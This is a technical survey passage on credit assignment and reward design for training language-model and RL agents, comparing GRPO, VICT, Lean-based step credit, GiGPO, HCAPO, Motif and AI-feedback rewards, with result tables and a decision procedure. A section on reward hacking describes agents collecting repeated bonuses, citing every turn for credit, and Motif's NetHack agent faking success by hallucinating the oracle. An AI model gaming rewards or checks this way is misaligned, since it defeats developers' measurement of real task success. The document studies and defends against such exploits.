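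Episodes for language-model agents typically run from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026). In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode.

The text alone may not reveal which actions helped. Suppose an agent happens to send a booking request twice whenever the server is overloaded and once otherwise, every booking succeeds, and the log does not record the load. The second request may have been necessary under load, or it may have been unnecessary then and would have booked two tickets at any other time. Sending the request twice helps on average in the first case and hurts in the second, but the logs are identical. Zhang uses an example of this form to prove that text, actions and outcomes may not determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative.

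### The same credit for every action

Many methods for training these agents avoid learning a value function, because a value network as large as the policy needs a lot of memory and is hard to train, as Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, runs the model several times on the same task and compares the results:

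A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R_i is the final reward of episode i, and every token that the model wrote in that episode gets the same advantage A_i.

The following example uses a task from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The agent has to heat an egg and put it on the countertop.

| Episode | Main actions | Reward | Advantage of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes egg, heats it, puts it on the countertop | 1 | 1.73 |
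| B | Takes egg, puts it on the countertop cold | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Takes egg, heats it, puts it in the sink | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Takes a potato | 0 | −0.58 |

The only mistake in episode C is putting the egg in the sink, but GRPO discourages taking and heating the egg just as strongly. If the agent in episode A also opened a drawer for no reason, that action gets an advantage of 1.73 too. Over many episodes, the right actions get higher advantages on average. Heating the egg already averages (1.73 − 0.58)/2 ≈ 0.58 in this group. But the number of episodes needed grows with the number of irrelevant actions. If all four episodes fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

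Adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward does not help in this setting. With a discount factor of 1, the term only lowers each return by Φ(s₀). All episodes in a group start from the same state, so subtracting the group's mean return cancels Φ(s₀). Reward code has to change the advantages of individual turns or tokens to assign credit more finely.

### VICT, which splits the final check into parts

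The program that decides whether an agent has succeeded often tests several facts and then reports a single number. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use the separate facts to decide which actions deserve extra credit or blame. Their method works as follows:

1. An engineer splits the final check into small checks, such as "the egg is hot", and writes code that combines them into the original score.
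2. A script runs this version on stored episodes and on altered copies of them. If its score differs from the original, training does not use the faulty checks.
3. The agent attempts each task eight times, and GRPO calculates the usual advantages from the original reward.
4. The code links actions to checks. An action gets a link if it changed something the check reads, revealed evidence for it, made a final commitment such as a purchase, or broke a rule.
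5. For each episode, a search finds a small set of checks that accounts for the result. If the episode has a positive advantage, undoing these checks would lower the score. If the advantage is negative, repairing them would raise it.
6. The method weights each of these checks by its effect on the score and divides the amount among the linked actions.
7. It adds this amount, up to a limit, to the GRPO advantage. Actions without a link keep their original advantage.

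In one example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to buy a tuxedo shirt with a given colour, size and maximum price. It finds a cheap T-shirt, selects the right colour and size, and buys it. GRPO penalises all of these actions equally. VICT is meant to give positive corrections for selecting the colour and size, and a negative one for the purchase.

The printed formulas do not fully show how a correct step earns positive credit in a failed episode. Step 5 identifies checks whose repair would raise the score, but repairing a check that the agent has already satisfied changes nothing, so that check's weight should be zero. Li and colleagues describe the signs in their examples as schematic.

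People appear to have written the checking code. The adapters that connect VICT to each environment's final check were 118 to 238 lines long and took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work. Tasks averaged about 6 checks in ALFWorld and WebShop and 10 to 11 in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. VICT made training on ALFWorld and WebShop 12% to 17% slower.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, succeeded on 93.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.6% of WebShop tasks with VICT, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% with GRPO. On τ-bench, a different model solved 56.6% of retail tasks and 45.1% of airline tasks with VICT, compared with 39.1% and 36.0% with GRPO and 51.3% and 40.0% with the best other method.

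The GRPO figures for ALFWorld and WebShop probably do not come from new runs, because they are identical to figures that Tan and colleagues took from earlier work. The comparisons between versions of VICT are more reliable because the versions use the same checks and differ only in how they assign credit.

| Credit rule (Qwen2.5-7B, three seeds) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| VICT with links shuffled at random | 79.4% | 67.3% |
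| Credit only for final commitments | 86.1% | 75.4% |
| Reward for every satisfied check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT without the search in step 5 | 90.4% | 80.1% |
| Full VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Shuffling the links removed nearly all of the gain, so it matters which action gets the credit. Rewarding every satisfied check achieved about two-thirds of VICT's improvement over the published GRPO figures. An engineer who already has separate checks could try this simpler version first, although it is easier to exploit.

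VICT depends on the agent sometimes succeeding. If all eight attempts fail with the same score, the GRPO advantages are zero and VICT makes no correction, even if some attempts came much closer than others.

### Step credit from the Lean proof checker

Checking mathematical proofs requires no new code, because a proof checker already examines each step. In the proof checker Lean, a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. Lean reports whether the whole proof is valid and, if not, which tactics caused errors.

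*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these reports into rewards for a model that writes a complete proof in one response. If the proof is valid, every tactic gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1. The training code subtracts the group's average success rate from these rewards and adds the result to the GRPO advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the tactic, so it determines the kind of step the model takes.

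Suppose one of four proofs succeeds, and another fails at its third tactic.

| Tactic | GRPO advantage | Added step credit | Total on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tactic in the valid proof | 1.73 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 2.48 |
| Before the error in the failed proof | −0.58 | −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 | −0.88 |
| At or after the error | −0.58 | −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 | −0.93 |

The correct early tactics in the failed proof now get less credit than under GRPO, and only 0.05 more than the faulty ones. The rule increases the contrast between valid and failed proofs much more than the contrast between good and bad steps within a failed proof.

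The experiments used two models with 7 billion parameters and two sets of problems, MiniF2F and ProofNet. The table shows the share of problems solved within 32 attempts.

| Starting model and training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, GRPO | 55.7% | 17.4% |
| STP-Lean, GRPO with step credit | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, GRPO | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, GRPO with step credit | 56.3% | 17.6% |

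The gains are between 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points, and the standard deviations are as large as 1 point. When Kim and Yun gave the same penalty to all tactics in failed proofs, the success rate of STP-Lean rose from 57.1% to 57.7% on MiniF2F and fell from 18.6% to 17.6% on ProofNet. This fits the arithmetic above, since a difference of 0.05 between correct and faulty tactics is too small to have a large effect. The method might do better with a wider gap.

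The experiments show that feedback from a reliable checker can be added with almost no extra computation, because GRPO already has to run Lean on every proof. They do not cover agents that act over several turns or reward code written by language models, since people wrote both Lean and the reward rule.

### Checks and judgements from a language model

A language model could write the separate checks for VICT from the source code of the final check. These checks would be easier to test than most of the reward code in earlier sections, because the original program gives the correct score for any episode. For the egg task, a model might write the following.

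```python
def parts(ep):                          # written by the language model
    return {
        "held":   ep.was_held("egg"),
        "heated": ep.is_hot("egg"),
        "placed": ep.location("egg") == "countertop",
    }

def score(ep):
    return float(all(parts(ep).values()))

for ep in stored_episodes + altered_episodes:
    assert score(ep) == original_check(ep)
```

This test can miss errors. Suppose the "held" check mistakenly always returns true. The agent cannot heat the egg and put it on the countertop without holding it first, so the combined score is still right in every real episode. But if each satisfied check earned a reward, the agent would be rewarded for picking up an egg it never touched. Each check therefore also needs to be tested on hand-made states with known answers. The links between actions and checks need separate tests too, because, as Li and colleagues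 note, comparing scores can miss mistakes in them.

Li and colleagues require checks that are executable or based on recorded evidence, because splitting a judgement into parts described only in words can be unreliable. They did not test model-written checks, so their results do not show how often a model would write correct ones. The milestones in *World Potential Model* do not show this either, because a vision-language model, rather than code, judges them.

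The agent can also judge its own progress. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment before each action. The training code scores a positive assessment as 0.1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −0.1. It multiplies the sum of these scores by a weight and adds the result to the task reward. The weight starts at 0, rises to 1 after a warm-up and falls back to 0 at the end of training.

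| Training (Qwen2.5-7B) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| GRPO, with written assessments | 92.2% | 72.5% | 76.6% |
| GRPO, with written and rewarded assessments | 95.3% | 75.4% | 80.5% |

Most of the gain came from writing the assessments, which also guide the next action. Rewarding them added about 3 to 4 points. The training code adds all the assessments into one total before GRPO calculates the advantage, so this reward can rank whole episodes more finely but can't separate good actions from bad ones within an episode.

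### Methods that need no reward code

GiGPO, a 2025 method, groups steps from different episodes that have identical observations and compares the discounted returns that followed each action, as *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. It adds the resulting step advantage to the GRPO advantage.

In the egg example, suppose the agent reaches the same observation in episodes A, B and C, with a cold egg in its hand. Ignoring discounting, the returns from that point are 1, 0 and 0, which give step advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The average advantage is 0.35 for heating the egg (A and C) and −0.71 for putting it down cold (B). Later, the agent holds a hot egg in both A and C. The returns from there are 1 and 0, so putting the egg on the countertop gets an advantage of 1 and putting it in the sink gets −1. GiGPO has therefore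 identified the mistake in episode C without any code that specifies what the task requires.

This works only if situations recur. Household rooms and shop pages often look the same in several episodes, but a long conversation rarely repeats word for word. The comparison may also be misleading when two identical observations follow different histories.

HCAPO, by Tan and colleagues, scores each action in hindsight. After an episode, it shows the model the successful outcome and calculates the probability the model then assigns to each action. It divides this score by the episode's average and multiplies the result by the return. If three actions score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the average is 0.8 and the ratios are 1.125, 1.125 and 0.75, so the third action gets less extra credit. Scoring takes only about 8% of the training time because the model generates no new text.

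An action that seems likely in hindsight did not necessarily cause the success. HCAPO also cannot separate good and bad actions in a failed episode with a reward of 0, because multiplying any ratio by 0 gives 0. It would therefore give the agent in episode C no credit for heating the egg correctly. HCAPO did make agents more efficient on WebShop, where they averaged about 5.8 steps per episode, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

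The next table compares success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. SALT compares episodes as paths through a graph to find where they diverge. GACA, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment*, mixes the two advantages that GiGPO uses and gives more weight to the step advantage when the model's response was unusual for that episode.

| Method | Source of step credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 77.6% | 66.1% |
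| SALT | Diverging paths | 77.8% | 76.2% |
| GiGPO | Repeated observations | 90.8% | 72.8% to 75.2% |
| HCAPO | Hindsight | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| VICT | Parts of the final check | 93.7% | 83.6% |
| GACA | Repeated observations, adaptive mix | 98.2% | 83.6% |

These figures do not show that VICT's access to the final check gives it an advantage. GACA matched it on WebShop and beat it on ALFWorld without any reward code, and HCAPO reached 96.9% on ALFWorld with an optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions. However, GACA's ALFWorld result comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, while VICT's averages the last five checkpoints of each of three runs.

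Differences in training setup can be larger than differences between methods. GiGPO reached 95.6% on ALFWorld in a newer training framework with four steps of history. With the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA's developers got 85.9% using only episode-level credit, compared with the 72.8% that other papers quote for GRPO. A fair comparison would require training all the methods in the same framework for the same number of steps.

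VICT can also be combined with these methods. Adding it to GiGPO gave 94.6% on ALFWorld and 84.7% on WebShop, slightly better than VICT alone.

### How paid steps invite reward hacking

Every rewarded step gives the agent another way to earn reward without doing the task. If the reward code for WebShop adds a bonus whenever the agent selects the requested colour, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by switching away from that colour and back, just as the DoorKey agent could by dropping the key and picking it up again. The repairs for DoorKey also work for WebShop.

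Making the bonus smaller is a weak defence with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail and one of them collects a bonus of 0.1. Its advantage is

(0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.033 ≈ 2.65

A full success would get the same advantage in a group with seven failures and no bonuses. Even tiny bonuses can therefore dominate training on hard tasks, where most groups contain no success. VICT avoids this problem by calculating the GRPO advantage from the original reward alone and limiting the size of its corrections, but the agent then learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails.

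An agent that assigns its own credit can also exploit that ability. In Yin, Yin and colleagues' (2026) *Self-Credit*, a search agent summarises its work during a long task and cites the earlier turns that mattered. Cited turns get more credit in successful episodes. Because the agent could cite every turn, *Self-Credit* looks for similar turns in the other attempts at the same question. Similar turns cited in both successful and failed attempts lose their extra credit, while those cited in several successes and no failures get more.

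With this correction, the method beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, with an 8-billion-parameter model. The test set has only 83 questions, so the difference is about seven. Yin and colleagues also found that the comparison between attempts mattered for models of different sizes.

Another defence is to fade out the added reward. Wang and colleagues do this with the agent's self-assessments so that the last part of training depends on the task reward. But while the weight on these assessments is 1, 30 positive ones add 3 to the return, three times the reward for success.

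Kim and Yun's rule gives an unnecessary but valid tactic in a successful proof the same credit as an essential one, which could encourage the model to pad its proofs. They found no sign of padding, as average proof length stayed stable during training.

None of these measures corrects a final check that accepts bad work. VICT's separate checks reproduce the original score, including its mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reports that a substantial share of the apparent successes on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data. It also warns that step rewards and evaluations may rely on the same assumptions about progress. If an engineer uses the same checks to train and evaluate an agent, a loophole in them raises both the training reward and the evaluation score. The engineer should therefore evaluate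 the finished agent with separately written checks that were not used in training.

To test whether a step deserves its credit, an engineer can restore the environment to the moment before it and try a different action. In the egg task, the engineer could run 30 continuations after heating the egg and 30 after putting it down cold. If 24 of the first group and 6 of the second succeed, heating raises the chance of success by about 60 percentage points. Zhang shows that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate if both groups start from the same full state and continue under the same policy. The full state includes any database or website behind the text the model sees, so giving the model the same text again is not enough.

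## Choosing between the forms

The right form of reward depends on what the task already provides: a success signal that a program can compute, variables that code can read, and some idea of how much each step is worth.

### The best case for each form

A whole reward makes most sense when nobody can write a usable task reward. Text2Reward's backflips, for example, had no task reward to add a shaping term to. A person can still recognise a good backflip on video, and that judgement can serve as a fitness metric for choosing among eight finished policies at 20 videos each. It is far too slow to serve as a task reward, which has to keep up with the simulator and may be needed in each of 5,000 training episodes.

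When the task reward is correct but delayed, adding a shaping term keeps that reward as the definition of success, and the code only has to estimate how close the agent is to succeeding. If the engineer correctly converts that estimate into a potential, a mistake in it can waste training time but cannot change which policy is best.

Learned step rewards suit tasks where an engineer can list the factors that matter but doesn't know how much weight to give each one. For a running robot, the factors might be speed, posture and energy use. Each finished episode gives one more equation for estimating the weights, provided the returns differ between episodes.

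These forms of reward code all need named variables. A camera image of a towel contains only pixel values, so code cannot look up "left corner" in it. AI feedback avoids this problem by having a language model compare pairs of observations and training a small network to score observations based on its choices. The network then supplies the reward at every step without further calls to the language model.

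### Motif, a reward learned from game messages

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, built such a reward for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The game shows a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." The method has five steps:

1. Agents trained on the game score play about 10,000 episodes. The researchers keep the observations but no actions or rewards.
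2. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, reads pairs of messages and picks the better one, or neither.
3. A network learns a score r for each message, so that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).
4. Scores below a threshold become zero. The program divides the others by N³, where N counts how often the message has appeared in the episode.
5. The agent trains on the result, either alone or added to the task reward.

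Step 4 closes the dropped-key loophole because an agent that triggers the same message forever earns a total of at most about 1.2 times the first reward (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …).

Agents trained on Motif's reward alone scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. On two harder tasks, reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels, agents made progress with Motif's reward alone and more when the task reward was added. The task reward alone and a novelty bonus both had a success rate of zero. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, agents learned faster with Motif than with the novelty bonus but ended with a lower success rate.

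Adding the task reward also led the agent to exploit a flaw in the oracle task, which requires it to find a character deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations, and then wait until a passing monster looked like the oracle, which the environment counted as success. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find this exploit. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the learned reward gave the agent new capabilities that it could then use to exploit the task reward. With a reworded prompt that meant almost the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon as intended.

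### Four forms compared without a task reward

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared AI feedback with three other ways of getting a reward from a model:

- **Direct scores:** the model reads an observation and writes a number, for example from 0 to 5.
- **Reward code:** the model writes a program, which it updates during training.
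- **Embeddings:** an encoder turns the observation and a description of the goal into lists of numbers, and the reward is their similarity.

The learner received no reward from the environment. The tests covered five hard web tasks from MiniWob, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and three MetaWorld robot-arm tasks seen through a camera. Llama 3 handled text, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, handled images. Each result is an average over 10 seeds, with learning settings taken unchanged from earlier work.

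AI feedback was the only form that worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short MiniWob tasks but fell far behind on NetHack. Embeddings did worst overall. Reward code did well only where it could read symbolic features, meaning named quantities such as an object's position.

The weakness of direct scores also shows in DoorKey. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) asked Llama 3.2 to rate each new view from 0 to 10 and added the rating to the task reward and a novelty bonus. They report a significant improvement over the novelty bonus alone. But they ran each version only three times, and one run of each version earned almost nothing. The best run used the novelty bonus without the ratings.

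The model may not have to compare pairs. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that learning from preferences is more complicated than asking the model for a reward directly. It cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which some simpler ways of using the model's answers worked surprisingly well.

### How much help the reward code had

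An appendix to the four-domain comparison tests reward code on MetaWorld with different models and different information.

| Reward | Model | Extra information | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading images | GPT-4o | None | 0% ± 1 |
| Code reading images | GPT-4o | Expert demonstration | 79% ± 7 |
| Code reading robot and object variables | Llama 3 70B | None | 0% ± 1 |
| Code reading robot and object variables | Llama 3 70B | How the environment works | 10% ± 3 |
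| Code reading robot and object variables | GPT-4o | None | 5% ± 3 |
| Code reading robot and object variables | GPT-4o | How the environment works | 76% ± 6 |
| AI feedback from images | PaliGemma | None listed | 72% ± 8 |

With a strong model and enough information, reward code matched AI feedback. The differences between 72%, 76% and 79% are within the error margins. Even with access to the variables, GPT-4o reached only 5% without an explanation of the environment, compared with 76% with one. With the same explanation, Llama 3 reached only 10%.

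The main comparison probably understates what reward code can do. The printed prompts for the text domains contain some observations and a request for code that "will help make progress towards the goal", but no explicit request for a reward function and no list of the available variables. The comparison also didn't include a search like Eureka's, which picks the best of many programs by task success.

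AI feedback also received extra help on one MetaWorld task, sweeping an object into a hole. Its success rate was only 15% at first, but rose considerably after Klissarov and colleagues trained PaliGemma on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o. It is unclear from the paper whether the 72% in the table includes this extra training.

They also compared AI feedback with human-designed rewards. AI feedback averaged 89.93 over the four domains and the human rewards averaged 86.3, again with the extra training for MetaWorld. They describe the two as roughly equal and note that an expert could always write a better reward.

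The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and no exact replication with newer ones has been found. In a check with other models from the same period, Qwen 2.5 performed about as well as Llama 3, while Llama 3.2-V clearly beat PaliGemma on MetaWorld. The gap between Llama 3 and GPT-4o suggests that reward code may gain more from newer models than AI feedback does, although code written by a better model still cannot use a variable it has no access to.

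The study closest to a replication is *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), which compared Eureka, Text2Reward, image similarity and three kinds of AI feedback on ten simulated manipulation tasks, using the same learning algorithm and settings. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the code, and Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled preferences for most of the AI feedback. The paper's own method adds a learned reward to a code reward, each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the paper reports that it outperformed the existing methods. However, each result averages only three runs, and the AI feedback baselines had an extra phase of unsupervised training.

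Ni and colleagues give a good reason for combining the two. In a hammering task, a search that selects programs by task success can favour one that leads the agent to drive the nail with the hammer's handle. They instead keep the program that best matches the model's preferences between recorded clips, which doesn't require a training run for each candidate.

*VLM-AR3L* (2026) also combines two signals, an absolute score and a relative comparison, both from a vision-language model. It reports better results than those obtained with human-made rewards on several tasks. According to the paper, absolute scores work well when progress is easy to define, and relative comparisons work better for ambiguous or cyclic tasks.

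### Why AI feedback can help with credit assignment

Klissarov and colleagues plotted the learned reward over one episode of DoorKey-8×8, and it singled out the moments when the agent picked up the key and opened the door. Agents trained on this reward reached a high success rate in far fewer steps than agents trained on the sparse reward. As with any dense reward, some of that speed may come from better exploration.

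A second test, more specific to credit assignment, measured how closely the value functions of policies at different stages of training correlated with the learned reward. In Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld, the correlation grew as the policy improved and was higher than with the environment's own reward. For a near-optimal Wordle policy, it was almost perfect. The language model had in effect estimated how promising each situation was for a good player, which an agent would otherwise have to learn from delayed outcomes.

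A score that resembles a value function also makes a good potential. An engineer with a correct task reward can therefore reward the agent for the change in the score, instead of using the score itself as a reward and limiting repeats, as Motif does.

The language model's estimate is limited by its knowledge of the task. When Wordle's colour code was altered, the learned reward correlated very poorly with the optimal values. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation. On NetHack, scores learned once from old recordings also failed when a request for exploration in the prompt replaced the division by N³. That version worked only when the model kept judging new behaviour and compared sequences instead of single observations.

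### Why whole rewards and shaping terms are hard to compare

The two forms are closer than their names suggest. A whole reward usually contains the model's own version of the task reward, R̂, and some intermediate rewards F:

whole reward = R̂ + F
task reward with shaping = R + F

If R̂ equals R and both forms use the same F, the two forms are the same function. Keeping the task reward matters only where R̂ is wrong, for instance because the code treats the square next to the goal as the goal. Published methods almost always also differ in F and in many other ways.

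| Study | Use of the task reward | Training runs behind one reward | Model | Prompt and feedback | State information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Success ranks finished policies | 80 per search | GPT-4 | Scores and training records | Environment source code |
| Text2Reward | None in training | One per round of comments | GPT-4 | Comments from people | Python classes |
| LaRe | Returns train the decoder | 1 | GPT-4o | Five drafts, then a merge | Meaning of each number |
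| ARM-FM | Added to the machine's reward | 1 | GPT-4o | Corrections by a critic or a person | Full grid for the code, stage for the agent |
| PRM4RL | Success bonus | 1 | GPT-4o | One request | Python classes, subtask name for the agent |
| Wang and colleagues | Passed to the code | 1, plus up to 3 probes | Mainly Claude Haiku 4.5 | Probe results and a list of mistakes | Named variables and event descriptions |
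| Klissarov and colleagues | None | 1 | Llama 3, PaliGemma or GPT-4o | Example observations | Text, images or variables |
| Ni and colleagues | None in their own method | 1, with candidates checked on clips | GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Preferences between clips | Variables for the code, images for the learned part |

PRM4RL beat Text2Reward, for example, but Zhang and colleagues reused Text2Reward's published programs on seven tasks, and GPT-4 had written those programs. PRM4RL's functions came from GPT-4o, and its agent also received the name of its current subtask.

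Extra inputs to the agent can matter more than an added reward. In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model writes both new features for the agent to observe and an added reward. Removing the reward had little effect on performance, particularly on MuJoCo's simulated robots, while removing other parts of the method reduced it sharply.

The term "shaping" can be used loosely. In the 13-environment study by Wang and colleagues, the generated function takes the task reward as an input and returns the reward the agent trains on, so it may add to the task reward, rescale it or leave it out.

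The better-controlled tests address a different question, whether to reward an agent with its progress score or with the change in that score. PRM4RL's agents did worse when rewarded with the score itself, although it is unclear whether they still received the success bonus. *Tev* (2026) tested the same choice on a language-model agent with 9 billion parameters, in a fixed set of training environments. Rewarding the change in score raised the success rate on the first attempt by 0.04 over a reward given only at the end. Rewarding the score itself led to longer episodes, and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted its work.

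Motif comes closest to testing whether to keep the task reward, since it used the same learned reward with and without the task reward. Keeping the task reward usually helped. But the learned reward came from preferences and contained no R̂ that could be right or wrong.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment that varies only the presence of the task reward has turned up, though a longer search might find one. It could look like this:

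1. Ask one language model, with one prompt and one list of variables, for ten programs. Each program returns a success reward R̂ and a progress score Φ.
2. Build four rewards from every program, as in the table below, with a weight c fixed in advance.
3. Train five agents on each reward, with the same seeds, observations and number of steps. This takes 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 runs. Five more runs on R alone give a baseline.
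4. Compare only task success, program by program.

| | Progress paid at every step | Change in progress paid |
|---|---|---|
| Environment's task reward | R + cΦ(s′) | R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Model's own success reward | R̂ + cΦ(s′) | R̂ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |

Comparing the rows would measure what the real task reward adds, and comparing the columns would measure the effect of the rule for giving reward. On DoorKey the rows might well perform about equally, because a check for the goal square is hard to get wrong. The experiment should therefore include a task whose success condition is less obvious, such as one where a peg has to be fully inserted. Testing ten programs would be more useful than running one program with many seeds, since most of the variation on DoorKey-8×8 came from differences between programs.

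Another round could give both forms the same search budget, for example eight programs and eight training runs. This would show whether a search corrects a wrong R̂ often enough to make the task reward unnecessary during training.

### A decision procedure

Until someone runs that experiment, engineers have to choose a form based on what the task provides. They can go through these questions in order and stop at the first answer that fits. The counts are approximate and assume one seed.

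| Question | Answer | Form to use | Model calls | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a program score every episode correctly? | No, but code can read the relevant variables | Whole reward | 8, for two rounds of four programs | 8 |
| | No, and there are only images or free text | AI feedback as the whole reward | One per comparison, often thousands | 1, plus runs to collect observations |
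| 2. Does the agent learn well enough from that score alone? | Yes | No added reward | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Can code read the variables that show progress? | No | AI feedback as a potential | One per comparison, often thousands | 1 |
| 4. Is the score a sum of many contributions of unknown size? | Yes | Latent reward | About 6 | 1 |
| 5. Does the next useful step depend on events that the state does not record? | Yes | Reward machine, paid through potentials | About 10 | 1 |
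| 6. Does none of these apply? | Yes | Potential-based shaping term | 1 to 4 | 1, plus up to 3 short probes |

Question 2 comes early because added rewards made results worse on LavaGap and FourRooms. Answering it takes one run, which also serves as the baseline for everything that follows.

In the second row, the agent has to receive the AI feedback score itself as its reward, in episodes of fixed length. The engineer should not turn the score into a potential. Without a task reward, potential-based shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so every policy is equally good.

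**DoorKey-8×8** scores every episode correctly, but PPO without shaping reached only 2.3% success, so the engineer moves on to question 3. The simulator reports the key, the door and the agent's position. The score comes from a single event, so a latent reward would help little. A reward machine is optional because the state already records whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open. The remaining choice is a potential that rises when the agent gets the key and again when it unlocks the door, perhaps with a small distance term within each stage. This takes three model calls and 4,500 episodes, made up of three probes of 500 and a full run of 3,000. If the engineer had only pictures of the grid, the answer to question 3 would be to use AI feedback as a potential.

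Suppose a simulated robot arm has to fold a towel neatly, and no program can tell whether it has succeeded. If the simulator reports the positions of the towel's corners, the language model should write the whole reward function. It writes four programs in each of two rounds, and a person watches 20 videos of each of the eight resulting policies, 160 in all. The programs should include a penalty for excessive force, because excessive force is hard to see on video.

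If only camera images are available, a vision-language model compares images of half-folded towels, and the agent receives a score learned from these comparisons at every step. Suppose the score is 1 for a neat fold and close to 0 before that, and every episode lasts 200 steps. Folding the towel by step 100 earns about 100, and by step 150 about 50, so the agent learns to fold quickly. If the episode ended as soon as the towel was folded, the same score would reward the agent for stopping just before the fold is finished.

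Many robots fall between these cases because they have reliable readings of the gripper but only images of the cloth. The engineer can follow Ni and colleagues and use code for what the sensors measure and a learned score for neatness. It also helps to check candidate programs against recorded clips before training, since every training run takes hours on a physical robot.
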